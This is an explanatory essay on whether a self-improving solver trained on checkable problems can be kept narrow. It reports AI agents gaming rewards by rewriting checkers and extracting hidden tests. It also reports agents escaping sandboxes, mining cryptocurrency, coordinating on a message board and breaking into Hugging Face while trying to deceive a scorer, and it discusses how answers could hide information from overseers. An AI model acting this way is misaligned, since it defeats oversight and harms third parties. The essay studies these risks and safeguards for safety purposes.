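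This complicates one possible repair to the loop, which is to add "improve this solver" to the training problems so that the solver doesn't lose its ability to improve itself. If the operators score each version on what its own successor achieves, they reward it for later results as well as its own answers. A version could then gain by helping its successor, even if it gave up 0.01 on the ordinary problems, as long as the successor's score rose enough. The operators can avoid this by having each version improve a fixed collection of other programs instead, so that the score measures skill at improving solvers without rewarding a version for helping its own successor.

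## What trained models have done when the score could be raised another way

A solver can leave its task without having any outside aim if it has a way to raise its score that is easier than finding a right answer. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising a score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from about a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets and never finished the race. A solver could exploit the subset-sum checker in the 2012 post in a similar way, because the checker accepts an answer that uses one number three times.

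### Cheating within the task

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking on a puzzle that would fit easily into the 2012 training set. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, for example 2, 3 and 4 to make 24. It receives one file that states the puzzle and leaves a space for the answer, and another that contains the checker. The model can edit both, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target to something easy or rewrite the checker to accept any answer. Training rewards it if the checker in the file accepts the answer. The researchers separately record whether the answer solves the original puzzle, so they know exactly how often the model earns the reward without solving it.

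Eight models practised this way. Six got better at the puzzles and two learned to cheat. One of these two ended up cheating on about 60% of the puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then first trained the models that hadn't cheated to imitate about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. All of these solutions had passed the checker, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini cheated. After the same practice as before, two of the models cheated on more than 80% of the puzzles, two smaller ones cheated on fewer than 20%, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated. A few examples of cheating can therefore make a model cheat much more often, though the effect depends on the model.

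The checker in this experiment was exact, but the model could rewrite it. jacobt's scorer keeps the problems and their checkers out of the solver's reach, which would have stopped both of these cheats. It wouldn't stop a solver from exploiting a flaw in a checker, or from copying an answer that someone had left where the solver could read it.

Larger models find cheats of this second sort on their own. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model included code in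 its trial submissions that revealed information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
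| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators ignore those five tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. When METR ignored the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of its own three figures a robust measurement.

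The 2012 scorer would behave as in the bottom row. It receives an answer and a step count, and nobody reviews how the solver found the answer. METR's reviewers could mark a cheat as a failure once they noticed it, but jacobt's loop would count it as a success and keep the version that cheated most effectively.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It would worry more if a later model showed much less cheating, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. How far a solver's clean record can be trusted therefore depends on how well people searched for cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

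### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

The models in *Countdown-Code* kept cheating when the task changed. Khalifa and colleagues gave them ordinary programming exercises with a few of the tests visible, and some wrote programs that just returned the answers to those tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar general tendency, in which training shapes a model's behaviour around whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards most reliably.

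In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much wider spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, set out the design, which they reproduced at the UK AI Security Institute:

1. The researchers teach a model some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on made-up documents that describe them or by describing them in its instructions.
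2. They train the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where these cheats work. Anthropic used tasks from the training of its commercial models.
3. Once the model cheats regularly, they test it in six kinds of situation that have nothing to do with the training tasks.

Anthropic models that had learned to cheat also pretended to be better aligned than they were, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged research on AI safety. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

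Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks, so the reproductions matter. Golechha and colleagues used four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. When the instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings. The wider misconduct was much less consistent, and the largest model hardly changed. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager breaks the rules, which gives it a reason to invent a violation. The judges marked 65% of one model's attempts at this test as misaligned, but only 2.5% to 5.5% of its answers in the other three sets the researchers tabulated.

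Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, a study at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a correct program would fail and a cheat would pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models that practised with the loopholes closed also stayed much better behaved. For a solver of checkable problems, this suggests that learning to cheat causes the wider misalignment and that practice with a sound checker does not.

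Anthropic's most reliable countermeasure was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct didn't follow. A plausible explanation is that models learn from text in which cheating is associated with bad character in general. Rewarding a model for cheating when its instructions forbid it therefore pushes the model towards that character, but if the instructions allow cheating, the model is still obeying them when it cheats. Jose and Stastny also found that the method worked, with misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. They note, however, that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from it.

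Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards the model approved of reward hacking in conversation, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. A model's stated view of cheating is evidently a poor predictor of how training will affect it.

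### Acting outside the computing environment

In the experiments described so far, the models worked within the files and tools that researchers had given them. Some agents, meaning language models that can run commands and use tools over many steps, have gone beyond what they were given.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on a programming agent called ROME, describes such a case during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training machines, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but their training records showed that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone control the machine remotely. It had also used processors intended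 for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been instructed to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

The developers are describing their own system, and they don't say how often the behaviour occurred. They also don't explain how mining could have raised the agent's score, so "reward hacking" may be the wrong name for what the agent did. Reward may have strengthened a general habit of trying things out with the available tools, but that is a guess.

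OpenAI's technical report on a later incident shows a clearer connection with reward. On 8 May 2026, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through an internal service meant for installing software, but failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note on the same service, asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet.

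Training sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to make a social-media post show a particular time, although the site had no such setting. It gained control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident.

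These cases bear on the argument about the medieval peasant, who never learns to use a computer because his first clumsy experiments produce no wood. Unlike his, some of the agents' early experiments raised their scores, and their training text included the equivalent of a computer manual.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. A program can check a flag instantly, so the tasks resemble jacobt's training problems. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it had intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

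Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

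Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. Agents that could not solve a task in the intended way rarely gave up and instead looked for another way to pass.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The flag alone would have been enough, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. They therefore used the board largely to work out how to deceive this second check, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for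 solutions online more, but agrees that many continued the attack for days after they had the flag because of what they believed about the scorer.

OpenAI's version of the scorer had no second check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. The agents attacked because they misunderstood how the test worked. jacobt's safety argument starts from what his scoring rule actually rewards, but this incident shows that a capable solver may act on what it believes the rule rewards.

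Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as an attempt to raise their own scores. Agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help others. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it, even though their written reasoning showed they recognised it as out of bounds. A few agents refused. OpenAI believes the communication began as a carry-over from training in which agents work together on shared tasks.

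Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. They couldn't question the internal model, and OpenAI withheld some details of its training. They also didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The basic facts are better supported, because OpenAI's own investigation agrees with theirs.

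The share of agents that joined is not a good measure of how these models usually behave. OpenAI later found that its production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

### The test case: impossible problems and a growing budget

The incidents contradict the assumption that a checkable score gives a solver no reason to look outside its task. The July agents had tasks that were easy to check, and their efforts to pass led them into another company's computers. This didn't require the long-term planning that jacobt's short-sighted scoring is meant to discourage, because the agents were trying to pass their current test.

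jacobt's claim about a solver with no tools and no knowledge of the world remains untested. All of these agents ran on language models, and the ones that left their environments could run commands and reach shared services. A hand-written program that receives a formula and returns a string has none of these advantages, and the peasant argument still applies to it. The incidents also provide little evidence about inner aims that stay hidden until a later opportunity. The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and most of it concerned the test.

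The test case falls between the two, because its solver has a language model's knowledge but can act only through the answers it returns and the code it writes. If the checkers for satisfiability and proof are sound and the solver can't tamper with them, it has little opportunity to cheat, and so there is little cheating that could lead to wider misconduct. Scheduling needs more care, because people have to write down the rules of each problem and may leave one out.

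Impossible problems are a less obvious danger. Many formulas have no satisfying assignment, and many mathematical statements have no proof. Under jacobt's formula, a solver that fails scores zero whether it stops after ten steps or after a million, so the loop never selects for giving up. The operators could let the score fall below zero, so that a failure after a million steps scores lower than one after ten. The solver would then learn to stop early, though it would also give up on some problems it could have solved.

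The loop itself sets the most troublesome problem of this kind. Once the solver is about as good as it can get, "write a better solver" has no answer, and the loop doubles the budget after each failure. In the July incident, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. The solver would have the scorer's source code, so it would not need to break into another company to learn how the scorer works, but it would have an ever-growing budget in which to look for a flaw. The scorer runs the program that the solver submits, and that program could exploit a flaw in the scorer or the sandbox. The models in STOP sometimes removed a restriction from the code they were improving. Limiting the number of doublings would reduce this danger, but the loop would miss improvements that take longer to find.

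## Restrictions meant to keep a solver narrow, and what each leaves open

Even if a scoring rule can't guarantee how a solver behaves, the solver's operators can restrict what it learns, how it runs and which answers they accept. Each restriction blocks some route to general capability or escape, but also makes the solver less useful.

### Problems that reveal nothing about the world

A commenter on *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* suggested giving the solver only abstract mathematical problems from which it provably can't infer enough about the outside world. A solver that started with no knowledge of people or networks would then have no way to acquire any, so it could hardly plan to deceive its operators or break into other computers.

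This restriction is hard to enforce. Engineers often look for faults in a chip by translating its circuit into a satisfiability formula, which keeps much of the circuit's structure. A large collection of industrial formulas therefore contains a lot of information about how people design hardware. Operators could train on random formulas instead, but those lack the regularities that make practical problems easier to solve. The 2012 loop also breaks the restriction on its own, because the task "write a better solver" includes the scorer's source code.

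The restriction would also rule out most of the uses on jacobt's list, including protein folding, engineering design and prediction from recorded data. Someone could still translate those problems into formulas, but the formulas would contain the information the operators wanted to keep out.

### Resetting the solver after each problem

The same commenter wanted to restore the solver to its previous state after each problem, so that knowledge would not accumulate. This would stop the solver from assembling a picture of the world from many harmless problems, and would block any plan that depends on remembering an earlier run.

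But a reset erases only the solver's own memory. If a school uses the solver's timetable on Monday and gives it the week's attendance records with a new problem on Friday, those records contain information about the timetable's effects. The OpenAI agents got around a lost memory in a similar way, by leaving notes for one another on a shared service.

Another commenter replied that resets would leave the solver stuck at local maxima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. This is a fair concern about progress from one problem to the next, since Solomonoff's training sequences work only if each solution can build on the earlier ones. But it overstates the effect on a single problem, because a reset doesn't affect the search within it.

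A reset during training would also undo every improvement the loop has accepted. Operators would have to let the loop finish, freeze the resulting solver and reset it only between real problems, so resets would offer no protection during training.

### A sealed run with a fixed budget

jacobt's own precaution was to disconnect the machine from the internet, physically if necessary, until the solver had produced its answer. Together with a fixed limit on steps, this stops the solver from acquiring more computers or communicating during the run, provided the sandbox has no flaw. The solver also loses live data, experiments and any problem that takes more steps than the limit allows. The 2012 loop, with its doubling budget, doesn't meet this condition as written.

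The solver's answer still leaves the machine. jacobt expected at worst a bad answer, not an underhanded one, but he was relying on his argument about short-sighted scoring. Without that argument, it helps to measure how much freedom the solver has in choosing its answer. If a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, the solver can only return it or fail. If the formula has 2^20 (about a million), the solver's choice can carry 20 bits of information. When the solver stops can carry another 20 bits if the limit is a million steps. If the answer is a 100-kilobyte program, it can carry up to 800,000 bits, more than enough for a hidden function.

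Operators can reduce this freedom. If they hold every answer until the budget runs out, the stopping time reveals nothing. They could also require the first valid answer in a fixed order. For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) has two solutions. If false comes before true, the first has a false and b true. The checker must also confirm that a and b can't both be false, which follows from the first half of the formula. For a large formula, the solver would have to prove, for each variable it sets to true, that false would not have worked. Those proofs can be exponentially long, so the method suits only easy problems.

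### How a machine checks a proof

A stricter rule is to accept only answers that come with a formal proof. Lean is a language in which definitions, statements and proofs are all computer code. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean's compiler checks a proof by carrying it out step by step and keeping a list of the statements that still need proving. The proof is correct if the list is empty at the end.

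Suppose someone wants a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, neither of them negative. She specifies that the result must be at least as large as each number. A solver could submit this:

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat := a + b

theorem meets_spec (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b := by
  constructor
  · exact Nat.le_add_right a b
  · exact Nat.le_add_left b a
```

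The check goes as follows:

1. The list starts with one goal, that both inequalities hold.
2. The step `constructor` splits this into two goals, one for each inequality.
3. The next line names a theorem from Lean's library, which states that a is never greater than a + b. Lean replaces `larger a b` with its definition, a + b, confirms that the theorem matches the goal and removes the goal from the list.
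4. The last line does the same for b.

The list is now empty, so Lean accepts the proof. But given 3 and 4, the program returns 7. The proof is sound, and it covers every pair of numbers, which testing could not do. The mistake is in the specification, which should also have required the result to be one of the two numbers.

The operators don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because Lean would accept the same proof from anyone. For the same reason, the proof is no evidence of the solver's aims. A solver that misread the request and one that wanted the sum for its own purposes could submit identical code. Even with the missing condition added, the specification would leave the solver free to choose how long the program runs and how much memory it uses.

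Operators have to watch for two loopholes. Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which removes a goal without proving it, so they must reject any proof that contains it. They must also confirm that the solver hasn't altered the statement it was supposed to prove. With these precautions, a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests. David Dalrymple, who then directed a British research programme on verified AI, makes this point in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025): a program must be correct in all cases to pass, not just in the test cases. (ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds the programme.)

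### AlphaProof and its successor

AlphaProof is a powerful system that produces only Lean proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it learned. One language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. AlphaProof, which combines another language model with AlphaZero's learning method, then tried to prove or disprove them. Each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the model and prepared it for harder problems.

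For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days and contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. During the competition, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and trained on them. Resetting it between problems would still have allowed this training, but a tight limit on steps would not.

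AlphaProof could act only by proposing proof steps for Lean to accept or reject. This limited what it could do, but not necessarily what its language model had learned. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that a system with narrow outputs can be very useful, but weak evidence about how such a system would behave if it could act in other ways.

By 2026 a general model could do this work without specialised training. Tsoukalas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built agents in which the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Their strongest version, which could also call AlphaProof and build on earlier attempts, solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. The simplest version later solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones, while AlphaProof alone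 solved none of them. The comparison is biased against AlphaProof because the researchers chose these nine problems on the basis that the strongest agent had solved them, but it still suggests that broad training helps even with a task as narrow as writing Lean proofs.

The project also shows what proof-checking can and can't catch. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper statement marked `sorry`, even when its instructions forbade this. It sometimes justified such a statement by citing published results that didn't exist. The proof check caught all of this. But for two of the Erdős problems, the agent found valid proofs of statements that differed slightly from the intended ones. The mismatch came from the word "density", which roughly means the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set as N grows. Mathematicians define it in several ways because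 the share may never settle on one value. After people corrected the statements, the agent solved those versions too.

Operators could leave the solver almost no freedom by discarding each proof and announcing only that one exists, which is a single bit. Mathematicians would then lose much of what they want from a proof. The researchers' collaborators said that even failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. Most questions outside mathematics and software have no formal statement to prove.

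### Training in one domain

Operators could train a program from scratch on chip layout alone, the task of arranging components so that wires are short and signals arrive on time. The program would learn nothing about law or people, and its skill would probably transfer less to other problems than if it had practised on hundreds of kinds. The operators would need a separate solver for every other field, and would lose whatever help broad training provides.

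A narrow solver can still contribute to general AI. jacobt planned to use the solver to design better chips for it to run on. If its layouts made chips 10% faster, the solver would run 10% faster, and so would every other AI system that used those chips.

The layout could also contain something nobody asked for, such as an extra circuit with a hidden function, and a checker that measures only area, speed and power might not catch it. A simple fix here is to let the solver move the given components but not add any, and to compare the finished chip with the original design.

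The following table compares the restrictions.

| Restriction | What it closes | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely mathematical problems | Learning about people and networks from the problems | Knowledge already in the seed; applied problems disguised as formulas | Engineering, biology, prediction from data |
| Reset after each problem | Accumulating knowledge; plans that need memory | Plans within one problem; effects of earlier answers; the training period | Learning from one problem to the next |
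| Sealed run, fixed budget | Outside communication and extra computing power during the run | Flaws in the sandbox; harm done through the answer | Live data, experiments, long searches |
| Machine-checked proof | Wrong answers to the stated question | Errors and gaps in the specification; the solver's aims | Questions that nobody can state formally |
| Training in one domain | Much of the spread of skill to other fields | Wide effects of the domain's own products | Help from broad training; one solver per field |

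### Services, STEM AI and gatekeepers

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a larger version of the same idea in 2019. In his model, general capability comes from many separate AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services. Together, the services could do what people want from a general intelligence, though none would need aims beyond its own task.

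This approach doesn't control what people build from the parts. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying he assumes that concerns about the danger of agents are important. The post argues that anyone who can build a well-behaved general AI, from tools or otherwise, can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent.

In 2020, Hubinger examined a proposal closer to the 2012 solver, called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, methods for inspecting a network's internal workings, to make sure it wasn't modelling anything outside its sandbox. The main attraction is that a model without detailed knowledge of people would be much worse at tricking them.

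Hubinger thought the best possible solvers of such problems would probably still have reasons to gain resources at people's expense, so safety would depend on training never producing one. He also thought a model that considers only its own problems might create another model that considers more. To prevent this, the developers would have to rule out all internal search for goals or make sure that any such search was short-sighted, and it isn't clear that current tools could confirm either.

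He thought the economic cost might be acceptable, since advances in fields such as protein folding could be enormously valuable. But a model that knows nothing about people can't help make other AI systems act as people want. STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without helping to make AI safer.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, writes that its aims changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training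 specialised models into verification tools, and it now focuses on cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the web page for the £59 million programme, gives another reason. Rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can use an equally capable model without one.

The technical idea has a better record than the political one. In an earlier American defence project, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Ammann expects AI to make such proofs take far less work. She says trust will then depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, which people will still have to examine carefully.

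### Correct answers to harmful questions

None of these restrictions depends on who is asking. Suppose a user wants an input that crashes a popular program in a way that lets an outsider take control. A checker can run the program and confirm that the input works, which makes the input more useful both to the program's maintainer, who needs it to repair the fault, and to a criminal, who needs it to break in.

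jacobt, who considered misuse the biggest danger, thought the project would have to stay private. If the code got out, criminals could run it on networks of hijacked computers and perhaps improve it faster than its owners could. But he also expected that the quickest way to make early progress would be to put the project online and pay the public for improvements. His tentative compromise was a public version, with a private team that kept some of its own improvements back. A commenter thought that the situation would be stable only while a very safety-conscious project had a monopoly on the technology.

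A monopoly is much harder to imagine now, because companies publish the weights of capable language models, and Zelikman and colleagues built their improvement loop from a short program and a commercial model. The owner of a particular solver can still screen users and refuse some requests, but this requires judging what an answer is for, which no fast checker can do. Once a user has translated a request into a large formula, even an expert may not be able to tell whether it describes a weapon design or a timetable.

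### Why owners connect a solver to the world

Developers also face commercial pressure to loosen restrictions. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only compute, while people approve and carry out every action, will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act and learn for themselves.

The boiler whose settings a solver plans illustrates the argument about efficiency. If the caretaker spends a minute approving each hourly setting, one building takes 24 minutes a day. A company with a thousand buildings would need 50 people working eight-hour days to approve settings, when a short script could approve them automatically.

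The argument about intelligence is a weaker objection to restricting a solver to a narrow output. Agents are often better problem-solvers because they can choose what to compute or test next, but they can do this without access to the outside world. The 2026 proof agents get much of the benefit inside Lean, where they decide which helper statements to try and what to do when one fails. The commercial reasons to provide outside access would remain even if it made the solver no more intelligent.

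The solver could also recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* considers a person who asks a tool for the best plan within the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may put it in charge. The person can refuse, but that plan may really use fewer resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website to accompany a book on AI risk, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it.

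Some researchers accept the risks of much less restricted systems. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons. He expects the benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty, to outweigh its dangers. He believes people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should be among the builders. He also thinks self-improving methods can make AI safer, and points to programs he has worked on that automatically search for other models' failures.

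The last reason is the easiest to test, though a search can lead to repairs only for the failures it finds. Clune's argument depends heavily on his belief that self-improving AI is inevitable, but he offers no evidence that it is. If he is right, one laboratory's restrictions would at best set an example for the others. His company, which he mentions openly, gives him a financial interest in the conclusion. He also says he has lost sleep over the question.

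### The test case: restrictions on a seed that knows the world

If the solver starts as a language model, the restriction to abstract mathematics fails before the self-improvement loop begins, because the model has already learned about people, networks and sandboxes. Giving it only formulas doesn't remove that knowledge. Training on three families of problems may make it forget some of it, but nobody could rely on that, and a reset would restore whatever it forgot.

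The operators could restore the restriction by starting with an untrained network and formulas that a program generates. This would give up the main advantage of the new seed, and nobody has shown that such a network could learn to write better versions of itself.

Isolation, fixed budgets and exact checks are more useful than restrictions that rely on keeping the solver ignorant. Once training is over, the operators could run the solver on a sealed machine, reset it after each problem and release only answers that pass an exact check. For satisfiability, such an answer is a satisfying assignment or a proof that none exists, and for proof search, it is a proof that Lean accepts. A check on a schedule would still depend on how well people had written the rules.

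The training period is harder to restrict. Each new version of the solver is a program that the loop accepts for its score, and proving that it will do better on future problems is as impractical as it was for the Gödel machine. The operators would have to treat every version as untrusted, run it and anything it writes inside the sealed machine, and cap the budget. They would also have to keep the machine sealed even after the solver became good enough that a customer wanted it connected.
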